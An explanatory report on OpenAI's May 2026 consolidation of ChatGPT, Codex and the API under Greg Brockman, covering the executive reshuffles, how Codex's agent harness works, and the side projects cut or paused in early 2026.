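# OpenAI's May 2026 product reorganization under Greg Brockman

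## What did OpenAI sell, and who ran its products, before May 2026?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Elon Musk later sued it over that origin. It became widely known after releasing the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 15 May 2026, the company made Brockman, its president, the permanent head of product strategy and put ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and its service for software developers into one organization. For most of the year before that, Fidji Simo, a former Facebook executive whom Altman had hired to run the commercial side of the company, was in charge of its products, while Brockman spent the year working on data centers.

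### The products

ChatGPT is a general assistant for consumers and businesses that answers questions, drafts and edits text, searches the web and makes images. On closing a funding round that valued it at $852 billion, OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by the end of March 2026 and over 50 million paid for a subscription. *The New Codex Subscription Landscape* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the personal plans in April 2026 as Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20, and two Pro tiers at $100 and $200. Companies and universities buy separate plans for their staff and students. Since most users pay nothing, OpenAI had also begun a trial of advertising inside ChatGPT. In under six weeks, the trial reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), about 0.4 percent of the company's total.

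Codex, which OpenAI launched in April 2025, writes and changes software. A programmer describes a feature or a fault, and Codex edits the code, runs it and reports back. Several copies can work on separate tasks at once. Its users in early 2026 were mostly professional developers. In the first week of March, Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026) reported that OpenAI had named Cisco, Nvidia and Rakuten among the companies that had given Codex to their programming teams. The number of weekly users passed two million by the end of that month and three million by 10 April. Most of them paid for Codex through ChatGPT. OpenAI included it in the paid ChatGPT plans, sold extra credits to those who used up their allowance, and opened it to free users for a limited time. In April, OpenAI also began selling businesses seats for Codex alone, with no fixed fee and charges based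 on use, according to its *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026).

The API (application programming interface) is a paid connection that lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, such as a bank's help desk or a legal search tool. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of text that may be a word or part of one. Programmers can also run Codex through the API at ordinary API rates, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*. In March 2026 the API handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

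The newest of the four products was Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI released it for Mac on 21 October 2025 to both free and paying users. A panel beside the page lets users ask about what is on the screen, and in "agent mode" ChatGPT also operates the browser. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a dinner party, for which ChatGPT takes a recipe, finds a grocery store, fills a cart and orders the delivery. OpenAI limited agent mode to paying customers, so Atlas made money indirectly by giving people a reason to subscribe. It is unclear how many people used Atlas, because the company's March announcement included user counts for ChatGPT and Codex but not for the browser.

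Together these products brought in $2 billion a month in March 2026. More than 40 percent came from businesses, and OpenAI expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. The company's announcement did not break down revenue by product, which would be hard to do because a firm that buys ChatGPT for its staff gets Codex in the same subscription. OpenAI also announced a plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing in one application, which it called a "superapp".

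### Agents, harnesses and compute

Three technical terms recur in the story of the reorganization, and one example can explain them all. Suppose a shop owner has a folder of forty invoices and asks Codex to sort them by supplier and list the unpaid ones.

A language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in and produces text. It needs software around it, called a harness, that can open the folder. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex's harness works. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the owner's request, some standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of which folders Codex may change. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a finished answer or a "tool call", a request to run a command. Here the first reply would probably be a call to list the files in the folder. The harness runs the command, adds the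 list of files to the prompt and sends it all to the model again. The next reply may be a call to read the first invoice, and a later one a call to create a folder for a supplier and move six files into it. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the owner instead of another tool call.

An agent is a model and harness that together carry out a task in several steps with tools. Much of what makes it useful or safe comes from the harness. By default, Codex can edit only the files in the folder where it is working, and it has to ask before running a command that needs the network, such as one that emails the shop's suppliers. The harness also keeps the prompt from getting too long, since a model can take in only so much text at once. The prompt grows with every invoice, and when it passes a set size, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

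Codex began as a tool for programmers, but little of this has to do with programming. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Kahn in February 2026 that "there's very little that is specific to coding." Sottiaux wanted to bring Codex to office workers who had never written code, but conceded that it needed a good deal more security work first.

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that OpenAI needs to train and run its models. A simple question to ChatGPT may need only one pass through the model. The invoice task might need fifty, each with a longer prompt than the last, and Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. A company that moves its customers from chat to agents therefore needs far more chips for each customer, while its researchers are also asking for chips to train the next model.

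### The chain of command

In a May 2025 message to staff, Altman, the chief executive, divided the company's work into three "pillars" (research, compute and applications) and announced that Simo would run the third as "CEO of Applications" (OpenAI, 2025). The new division included all of OpenAI's products and its business operations (Kahn, 2025). Altman stayed in charge of the whole company and kept direct control of research, compute and a group called Safety Systems. Product staff and model safety staff therefore reported to Altman along separate lines.

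Simo knew consumer software and advertising better than AI research. She had run the Facebook app from 2019 to 2021 and then the grocery delivery company Instacart, which she took public in 2023. She had also sat on OpenAI's board for about a year. She started in August 2025. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer, began reporting to her, according to *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026). Nick Turley ran ChatGPT and Sottiaux ran Codex. Weil later became vice president of OpenAI for Science, a unit that applied the company's models to research, and left in April 2026.

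Altman's message had described the job modestly, as helping the company's "traditional" functions while it grew, but the job's scope expanded. Within a year Simo had brought advertising into ChatGPT, introduced a health version of it, started the super app and bought a technology talk show, TBPN. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI*, calls this list far from complete. Simo's title had become "CEO, AGI deployment". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of OpenAI's workforce was under her.

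### Brockman's career up to 2026

Brockman worked in engineering before he moved to products. He grew up in North Dakota, briefly attended Harvard and then transferred to MIT. In 2010 he dropped out to join the payments company Stripe as its fourth employee. He became Stripe's first chief technology officer and built much of its early software. In 2015 he left to help found OpenAI, where he also served as chief technology officer, as Thompson (2026) recounts in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

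In OpenAI's first years, Brockman did more than that title suggests. He was in effect its chief executive while Altman was still running Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*. Altman took over as chief executive in 2019, and Brockman's role became less public, but he kept writing code. A former OpenAI engineer told Goldman that in 2020, when the company had to prove that it could make money, Brockman "hacked together the first API one weekend". That API was OpenAI's first commercial product, so Brockman had partly built one of the three products he would take over in 2026.

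Former colleagues told Goldman that Brockman had great energy but was hard to work with. One said he would "work around people if necessary" when things moved too slowly. In 2023, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the board a document that set out concerns about alleged bullying by Brockman. OpenAI denies the allegations. A company spokesperson said that Sutskever later signed the petition for Brockman's return, and that the board's review found Brockman and Altman to be the right leaders. The colleagues spoke anonymously, which is a reason for caution, but several gave similar accounts of his pace.

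The petition dates from November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman resigned soon afterward. Investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, the board gave way within days, and Brockman came back as president (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). In August 2024 he went on leave, posting that it was his "first time to relax" in nine years. News outlets reported that he and Altman had agreed on the break because his leadership style was causing tension in the teams. OpenAI says Brockman chose it himself and had told everyone he would be back.

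Brockman returned in November 2024 to a new job leading a group named Scaling, which brought together research and product engineers to secure enough compute and get the most out of it. The group's work ranged from training new models to keeping ChatGPT running. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years. The head of the Stargate team reported to Brockman. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to data centers and chips, against revenue of about $13 billion a year, and Brockman was the executive responsible for turning those commitments into working data centers. He argued that the spending would pay for itself because ten times the compute would bring OpenAI close to ten times the revenue.

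At the start of 2026, Simo ran OpenAI's products, and Brockman worked on compute, which Altman had kept under his own oversight.

### The memo of 3 April 2026

That division lasted until 3 April 2026, when Simo told employees in a memo that she was taking medical leave for several weeks. She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic condition, and had relapsed shortly before she joined. She wrote that she had put off tests and treatment ever since to avoid missing a day of work.

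The Decoder reported that Brockman would lead the product organization and its plans for the super app while Simo was away. He was filling in for her, and she was expected back. Simo, who had warned staff against "side quests" only weeks earlier, wrote that she could not wait "to be back in the arena".

Three other executives took over the business half of her job, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser and Friar split the oversight of business and operations.

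In the same memo, Simo permanently moved Lightcap to a new job. He had been at OpenAI since 2018, first as chief financial officer and from 2022 as chief operating officer, according to Fortune (2026). He would now handle "special projects" and report directly to Altman. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) describes a planned joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses as one of his main efforts. Most of his old duties passed to Dresser, a former chief executive of the workplace messaging company Slack, who remained chief revenue officer. Kwon's strategy group took over the work with governments, including OpenAI for Countries, a program of partnerships with individual countries. The chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, also stepped down to recover from cancer, and Gary Briggs, who had once held the same post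 at Meta, filled in while he looked for a permanent successor.

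## What did OpenAI change on 15 May 2026?

On Friday, 15 May 2026, OpenAI made Brockman's product role permanent after he had filled it temporarily for six weeks. It put ChatGPT, Codex and the API under Thibault Sottiaux, who had been the head of Codex. Nick Turley, who had led ChatGPT since its launch, moved to products for businesses. ChatGPT and Codex remained separate products at that point.

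### The memo

Brockman set out the changes in an internal memo, which WIRED and The Verge both saw and quoted briefly. In the extract WIRED published, he wrote that OpenAI was consolidating its product work "to execute with maximum focus toward the agentic future" and wanted to win with both consumers and businesses. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* repeats this extract.

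According to the extracts in The Verge, OpenAI's product strategy for the year was to go all-in on agents. Brockman wanted the company to concentrate its investment on "a single agentic platform" and to offer everyone "one unified agentic experience" in place of separate ChatGPT and Codex products. These quotations come from AI Nexus Daily's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026), which carries the opening of The Verge's story. The platform is the machinery behind a product, here presumably the harness and tools that Codex already had, and the experience is what a customer sees on the screen. OpenAI could have run several apps on one platform, but Brockman committed it to a single experience as well.

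Brockman also wanted to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale", a phrase from the memo quoted in AIChief's *OpenAI Reshuffles Leaders to Conquer AI Agent Race*, a rewrite of The Verge's story. ChatGPT's audience was about three hundred times as large as Codex's, going by OpenAI's user counts from that spring.

OpenAI confirmed part of this on the record, telling WIRED that Brockman would now lead product strategy and continue his work on AI infrastructure, according to the passage by WIRED's Maxwell Zeff in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). The company also said that Simo was still on medical leave, that it expected her to return, and that she had worked directly with Brockman on the new structure.

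### The four units

Brockman divided the product organization into four units, which The Verge called pillars. TokenFeed's *OpenAI reorganizes again, this time with a single agentic vision* and AIChief, both drawing on The Verge's report, list the same four leaders.

**Core product and platform** went to Sottiaux. In a late 2025 interview, Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI's Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten*, he said he became interested in AI at seven, when he wanted to talk to his computer and wrote a program that simulated replies. He studied AI at university, founded a supply chain management start-up and took a job at Google unrelated to AI. He then moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, when it had about 400 people, and led its human data team for a time before the first Gemini models came out. He joined OpenAI shortly before it released o1, its first reasoning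 model, and built tools to help its researchers work faster.

Codex itself came from merging two prototypes that OpenAI's engineers had been using internally. One ran in a programmer's terminal and tried to solve each problem in a single pass, using background material the software selected for the model. The other was an agent that collected its own material and worked in a virtual sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the rest of the machine. OpenAI combined the two efforts into one team and one agent, and by the time of the interview about 95 percent of its software engineers used the result. Sottiaux had therefore already been through a smaller merger of the kind Brockman was asking for.

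Sottiaux's new job was far larger. He had been leading about 30 engineers, with researchers and product engineers working as a single unit. He now had ChatGPT and the API too, and his responsibilities covered consumers, businesses and developers, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT And Codex, Taps Greg Brockman To Lead Product Strategy*. He was also in charge of the planned super app. He kept Codex, but it no longer had a leader who worked on nothing else. In the Cerebral Valley interview, when asked about the main technical challenges, Sottiaux named the interface between people and a system as complex and unpredictable as Codex, and said that his team had not "cracked that one yet". This could be harder to solve for ChatGPT, because programmers will put up with an awkward tool if it saves them enough time, and most of ChatGPT's users are not programmers.

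**Critical enterprise industries** went to Turley, who had been running ChatGPT. A former product manager at Dropbox and Instacart, he had joined OpenAI in 2022. In December 2025, Altman issued a "code red" calling on staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. *The ChatGPT Product Chief Responding to a 'Code Red'*, a profile of Turley, then 30, by Muppidi, Drew and colleagues for The Information, suggested that the effort's success could hinge on him.

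Turley lost the company's most widely used product and got a share of the business market in return. The extent of that share is unclear, because Sottiaux's unit also served businesses and the published descriptions do not draw a sharp line between the two units. The name of Turley's unit suggests that Sottiaux would build the common product and Turley would adapt it to particular industries. There was a commercial case for such a split. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users* that large companies have tended to distrust platforms marketed as doing everything and to prefer tools that work with the systems they already have.

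Turley was also moving into a part of the company with a lot of turnover. In January OpenAI had put Barret Zoph, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, in charge of its push to win business customers, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC*. Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for enterprise applications, left in April. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, stayed in charge of sales, so Turley was responsible for the products themselves.

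Reports differ on whether Turley left ChatGPT altogether. Benzinga wrote that he would revamp enterprise products "while continuing his work on ChatGPT". The Decoder called him the previous head of ChatGPT and said he was moving to the enterprise division. Nolan, who interviewed Sottiaux in June, also called Turley the former head of ChatGPT. Benzinga's article was written partly with AI tools and summarizes WIRED's report, while Nolan was writing a month later, so it is more likely that Turley gave up the consumer product. He may well have kept working on the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to companies, which would explain Benzinga's wording.

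**Consumer areas such as health, commerce and personal finance** went to Ashley Alexander. She was co-head of product at Instagram before joining OpenAI in 2025 as vice president of product for its health business, according to AI News' *OpenAI hires Instagram and Doximity leaders for healthcare push*. In that role, she was responsible for building health products for individuals and care providers.

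In May, Alexander took on shopping and money in addition to health. ChatGPT itself had gone to Sottiaux, so The Decoder overstated her job when it said she would "take over consumer products". Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026) described her more exactly in August as the leader of "consumer verticals", meaning products for one area of life, and placed her one level below the top of the company. Her old job also included tools for doctors and hospitals, and it is unclear whether those stayed with her or moved to Turley, whose unit dealt with industries.

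**Core infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth** went to Vijaye Raji, who kept the title of chief technology officer of applications. Raji spent a decade at Meta leading engineering for large consumer products, then founded Statsig, which sells software for product experiments such as A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to two random groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI was already a Statsig customer when it announced in September 2025 that it would buy the company and hire Raji, who would report to Simo. His job was to lead product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, including infrastructure and "Integrity" (OpenAI, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025).

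Raji's new list of duties suits that background, since growth and advertising teams both depend on constant testing. The list omits product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, which presumably went to Sottiaux along with the products. It also omits integrity, which at consumer internet companies usually means work against spam, fraud and other abuse. Neither AIChief nor TokenFeed mentions who took over that work.

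The four groups would have to work together. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to explain a blood test and book a follow-up appointment. Sottiaux's staff would build the agent that does the booking, Alexander's would design the health features, and Raji's would keep the service running and measure whether people came back to it. If a hospital bought the same service for its doctors, Turley's staff would adapt it. Only Brockman had authority over all four groups, so disagreements between them would go to him.

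### What was new, and what had begun in April

On 15 May, OpenAI confirmed some earlier decisions and announced new ones about the level below Brockman. Brockman now held the product job in his own right rather than on Simo's behalf. OpenAI kept the April arrangement for the business side.

Brockman was already leading OpenAI's Scaling group, although AIChief reports that his job also expanded to include the company's "scaling" arm. OpenAI told WIRED only that he would keep his infrastructure work. Most likely, he now led both product and scaling permanently and gained no new staff on the compute side.

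The table compares who was responsible for what before Simo's leave and after the reorganization. The earlier structure is based partly on AIgazine's *OpenAI shakes up leadership*, which covers the changes OpenAI made at the start of the year.

| Area | Leader before 3 April 2026 | Leader from 15 May 2026 | When the change came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product strategy | Simo | Brockman | Temporary on 3 April, permanent on 15 May |
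| ChatGPT | Turley | Sottiaux | 15 May |
| Codex | Sottiaux | Sottiaux | No change |
| API | Part of Simo's division | Sottiaux | 15 May |
| Products for enterprise industries | Zoph (enterprise push as a whole) | Turley | 15 May |
| Health products | Alexander | Alexander, with commerce and personal finance | Wider role on 15 May |
| Advertising | Its own general manager | Raji | 15 May |
| Business and operations | Simo | Kwon, Friar and Dresser | 3 April |

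The arrangement in the second column was only a few months old. According to AIgazine, OpenAI gave ChatGPT, enterprise products, Codex and advertising separate general managers at the start of 2026 so that new research would reach customers sooner. AIgazine is a minor outlet, but Goldman's newsletter confirms that OpenAI reorganized in January and gave Zoph the enterprise job. If the rest of AIgazine's account is right, OpenAI tried separate leaders for its main products for about four months, then put two of those products under one person. Brockman preferred a single platform largely because compute was short and because of the direction the two products were already moving.

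### One organization, several products

On 15 May the super app was still a plan. OpenAI intended to build it gradually, first extending Codex to office tasks beyond programming and then adding ChatGPT and the Atlas browser. Headlines about the announcement tended not to distinguish between combining the teams and combining the products. The Next Web, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, although it noted in the article that OpenAI had given no launch date for a combined product.

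OpenAI planned to make Codex the base that its other products joined, even though ChatGPT had nearly all the users. Sottiaux confirmed this to Nolan at the Viva Tech conference in Paris in June, saying that his teams were working on bringing what Codex could do "directly to ChatGPT". He described the goal as one agent that could answer a quick question, plan and book a complicated trip, or build an app to help a child learn trigonometry. Five weeks after the reorganization, Nolan still described the merger of the two products as a plan.

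OpenAI had tried to sell agents to the general public before. Operator, which could browse websites and fill in forms for a user, never attracted many people. Sottiaux told Nolan that it launched before the models were ready, and that newer ones could use more tools, handle ambiguous instructions and work safely with more permissions. Sottiaux is the executive responsible for the next attempt, and in June there was no combined product to test that claim against. Reorganizing the teams also could not settle whether ChatGPT's users wanted an agent.

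The Next Web also expected the merger to lead to a single subscription tier, but this was the outlet's own inference. Brockman did not discuss prices or subscription plans in the quoted parts of the memo.

### Simo's place in the plan, and the first reactions

OpenAI told WIRED and TechCrunch that Simo had worked with Brockman on the new structure and that the company expected her back, but it gave no date. Her involvement, as OpenAI described it, counters the suspicion that Brockman had used her absence to take over her job. It was still unclear what job she would have come back to, since Brockman now permanently held the product half of her old one and three other executives were sharing the business half.

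In April, John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, wrote that he had no reason to doubt her medical leave was genuine, but would not be surprised "if she never comes back". He described the working environment at OpenAI as "not merely overwhelming, but torturous". He reprinted the comment the day WIRED's report appeared, linking to the report under a headline that sarcastically called OpenAI "a Very Stable Well-Run Company". He also mocked her title, asking what the point was of a chief executive for AGI deployment when there was no AGI to deploy.

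Gruber offered this as a hunch and cited no source inside the company. His remark about the working environment had some support in what Simo wrote in April about her postponed treatment. Later events also supported his guess about her future. *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Simo stepped back from the role in July to focus on her health. That does not show that OpenAI misled anyone in May, since it may have sincerely expected her to recover.

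Other early commentary focused on how often OpenAI was changing its structure. The Verge called the announcement "yet another reorganization". It was at least the third that year, after changes in January and April. TokenFeed joked that the organization chart had become "something of a living document". The Next Web remarked that OpenAI was answering Google's annual developer conference, due to start the following week, with an org chart. In 2024, OpenAI had unveiled a new model, GPT-4o, the day before that conference.

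*OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*, published a few days later by the market research firm EMARKETER, focused more on Codex. EMARKETER wrote that OpenAI was turning Codex from a standalone product into the foundation for everything it sold to consumers and businesses. The firm advised marketing departments to prepare for all-in-one AI systems and to look at tools like Codex for their own work. It also thought that missed financial and user targets may have sped up the reorganization.

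The Next Web questioned whether one person could run both the products and the data center program of so large a company. It answered that OpenAI's board trusted nobody else to do it. The article gives no evidence for this, and OpenAI's account of Simo's expected return suggests a simpler explanation, that Brockman was already doing the job when the company made it permanent.

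## Which side projects did OpenAI drop, and when?

OpenAI dropped its main side projects before Brockman announced the new structure on 15 May 2026. It removed purchases from ChatGPT at the start of March. Later that month, it announced the end of its video app Sora and shelved an erotic mode for ChatGPT. It broke up its science unit in April. Brockman announced no further closures in the published parts of his memo.

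### The "code red" of December 2025

OpenAI began narrowing its work on 1 December 2025, when Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). He wanted better personalization, image generation, speed and reliability (MacRumors, *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans*, 2025), and he wanted ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions (Becker's Hospital Review, *OpenAI's 'code red' forces slowdown in health AI agents*). To free people for this, he delayed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse (Associated Press, 2025).

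Altman postponed these projects but cancelled none of them. Fortune (2025) called the delay temporary, and OpenAI was running its advertising trial within a few months. Altman's goal in December was to move staff toward ChatGPT, whereas the following March OpenAI turned toward programmers and businesses.

### The "side quests" speech

Simo announced that second change of direction at an all-hands meeting, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 16 March 2026. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told staff, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Gizmodo. She wanted the company to get productivity right, above all for business customers. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI now believed that launching as many products as possible at once had left it vulnerable.

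Simo did not give staff a list of closures. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were still deciding which areas to cut and expected to tell employees in the coming weeks. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* cites a more sweeping account from CNBC, in which Simo said the company was pausing all side quests to concentrate on coding and business users. OpenAI had already made one of the cuts by then.

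### Purchases inside ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States. It let people buy a product without leaving the chat, first from sellers on Etsy and Shopify. Few merchants took it up. According to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, Shopify's president told an investor conference on 3 March 2026 that only about a dozen of the platform's merchants were selling through any AI tool, including ChatGPT. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) dates the feature's removal to 4 March, twelve days before the Journal's report on Simo's speech.

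On 24 March, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout had not offered enough flexibility, so merchants would use their own checkouts while the company worked on helping people find and compare products. People involved in the project told Modern Retail (2026) that Instant Checkout did not drive sales. Users were researching products in ChatGPT and buying them elsewhere. The two explanations could both be true, since a rigid checkout would put off merchants and a short list of merchants would put off buyers, but OpenAI gave only the first in its post.

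OpenAI stopped processing purchases but continued to add other shopping features. In the same post, it announced side-by-side product comparisons for all its personal plans and a Walmart app inside ChatGPT that accepts Walmart's own payments.

Eight months later, on 13 November 2026, OpenAI returned to payments by launching ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, for agents it calls "dots". According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user stores a card once. Before an agent buys something, the user reviews the items and total and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card's details. OpenAI takes no cut for now.

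ChatGPT Wallet addresses one problem with Instant Checkout, which required sellers to sign up. Businesses can accept Wallet payments with their existing systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). But they can still refuse purchases by AI agents. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would block them from booking tickets. The Wallet was first available only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, described it to CNBC as the next step after product discovery, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

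### Adult mode

OpenAI never launched its erotic mode. Altman promised it in October 2025, writing on X that OpenAI could keep minors out of sexually explicit conversations and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to release it in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again to work on higher priorities, according to Android Authority. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this, saying it wanted long-term research on the effects of such chats and on emotional attachment before deciding.

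The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to reliably undo the training that made OpenAI's models avoid sexual content. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of illegal acts that were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the work fitted the company's mission. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a small gain while it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

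Age checks were another obstacle. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behavior instead of asking everyone for identification. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system took minors for adults in roughly 12 percent of cases. At that rate, it would let through about 12 million of the 100 million weekly underage users The Decoder cites. OpenAI's own well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the feature.

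These reasons mostly concern safety and reputation, and they would have applied even if OpenAI had had engineers and chips to spare. Adult mode therefore fits the "side quests" label only loosely, although Simo's speech and the March delay probably made it easier to drop. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in force.

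### OpenAI for Science and the departures of 17 April

Weil had led OpenAI for Science since October 2025. Its main product was Prism, a workspace where scientists could use AI for research. On 17 April 2026, Weil announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI dissolved his unit. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the aim was to fold the unit's work into the groups that develop models, products and infrastructure.

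When OpenAI closed its OpenAI for Science department, Prism and the people who built it moved to Codex, and other research teams took over the rest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. The Decoder connects the move to the super app, which was to absorb Prism too. In July, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 put the department at about ten people and wrote that Prism had lost its place as a separate product (智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026)). The Next Web went too far in May when it wrote that the company had "halted" OpenAI for Science, because OpenAI kept at least part of the department's work.

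Two other executives announced their exits the same day. Bill Peebles had led the research behind Sora, which OpenAI was about to shut down. In his farewell note, he argued that a research lab needs variety to do well in the long run, and that focusing only on the most important thing is a trap. Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications and head of API engineering, wrote that he wanted to look after his parents before choosing his next job. His departure is weak evidence of a change in strategy, since OpenAI was putting more effort into his field.

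Weil ran science and Peebles ran Sora, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported the day they left. The Next Web's report on the May reorganization mistakenly called Weil "head of Sora", though it also said Peebles led the product. Its article from a month earlier, *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, gave both roles correctly.

### The dates together

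The table lists the four projects in the order in which OpenAI acted on them.

| Project | What it was | Decision | Date in 2026 | Stated reason | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | Purchases inside ChatGPT | Closed, with payment left to merchants | Removed 4 March, explained 24 March | Too little flexibility | Purchases by agents since 13 November, through ChatGPT Wallet |
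| Sora | App and model for making videos | Closed | Announced 24 March, app closed 26 April | Shortage of compute | Talks in October about passing it to a start-up |
| Adult mode | Erotic conversations for adults | Paused indefinitely before launch | 25 March | Need for long-term research | No launch date in September |
| OpenAI for Science | Research unit and its workspace, Prism | Absorbed by other teams | 17 April | To bring the work into the main model and product groups | Prism part of Codex in July |

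OpenAI made the last of these decisions four weeks before the reorganization, and by the time of the reorganization the Sora app had been offline for nearly three weeks. Some reports obscure this timing. The Next Web's summary of the May announcement puts the merger of OpenAI's products under Brockman and "killing side projects" in one sentence, as if both had happened that day, though the article itself traces the cuts back to December. An October article on Sora, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), dates the decision to abandon it to May, but the notice at the top of OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives 26 April as the date the product became unavailable.

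The same October article relays a report by The Information, *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, that OpenAI was negotiating with a new company founded by Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The start-up, rather than OpenAI, would run the product, adapting Sora and selling it to filmmakers, and OpenAI would receive shares in return. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which AI companies usually guard closely. Neither side had commented publicly.

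### What OpenAI kept or added

Simo's words, as CNBC reported them, imply that everything outside coding and business software would stop. A good deal continued.

**Image generation** was one of Altman's priorities in December and stayed in ChatGPT. In its notice about the end of Sora, OpenAI directs visitors to ChatGPT to make images. The company said it would not support video in ChatGPT.

**Advertising** went from a delayed project to a source of income within months. But by July, 智东西 was reporting strong opposition from users and doubts among advertisers about the results, so the business was less secure than its early revenue suggested.

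OpenAI released the **health** version of ChatGPT despite the delay to the agents, and Alexander still led its health work in August.

OpenAI scaled back its **hardware** work but did not drop it. The company was developing a device with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and planned to show it in 2026. According to court filings cited by Axios, it would not ship before February 2027. 智东西 lists hardware among the projects Simo scaled back, and suggests that this contributed to the April departure of Joanne Jang, whose OpenAI Labs group had explored new devices.

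OpenAI also added side projects. It told the press in March that it would move resources into robotics as well as agents. Axios reported that Simo announced the purchase of the talk show TBPN on 2 April, about two weeks after news of the speech came out. Some employees thought it was a late April Fools' joke, according to 智东西. The hosts were to advise OpenAI on communications.

Cost and expected return explain most of these choices better than whether a project was core business or a side quest. Advertising earns money from people who already use ChatGPT, and a talk show needs few engineers or chips. Instant Checkout brought in little money, and adult mode's expected return was small for the risk. Hardware and robotics fit this explanation less well, because both are expensive and neither was close to producing revenue. OpenAI seems to have kept them as long-term bets, and Peebles would have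 defended Sora the same way.

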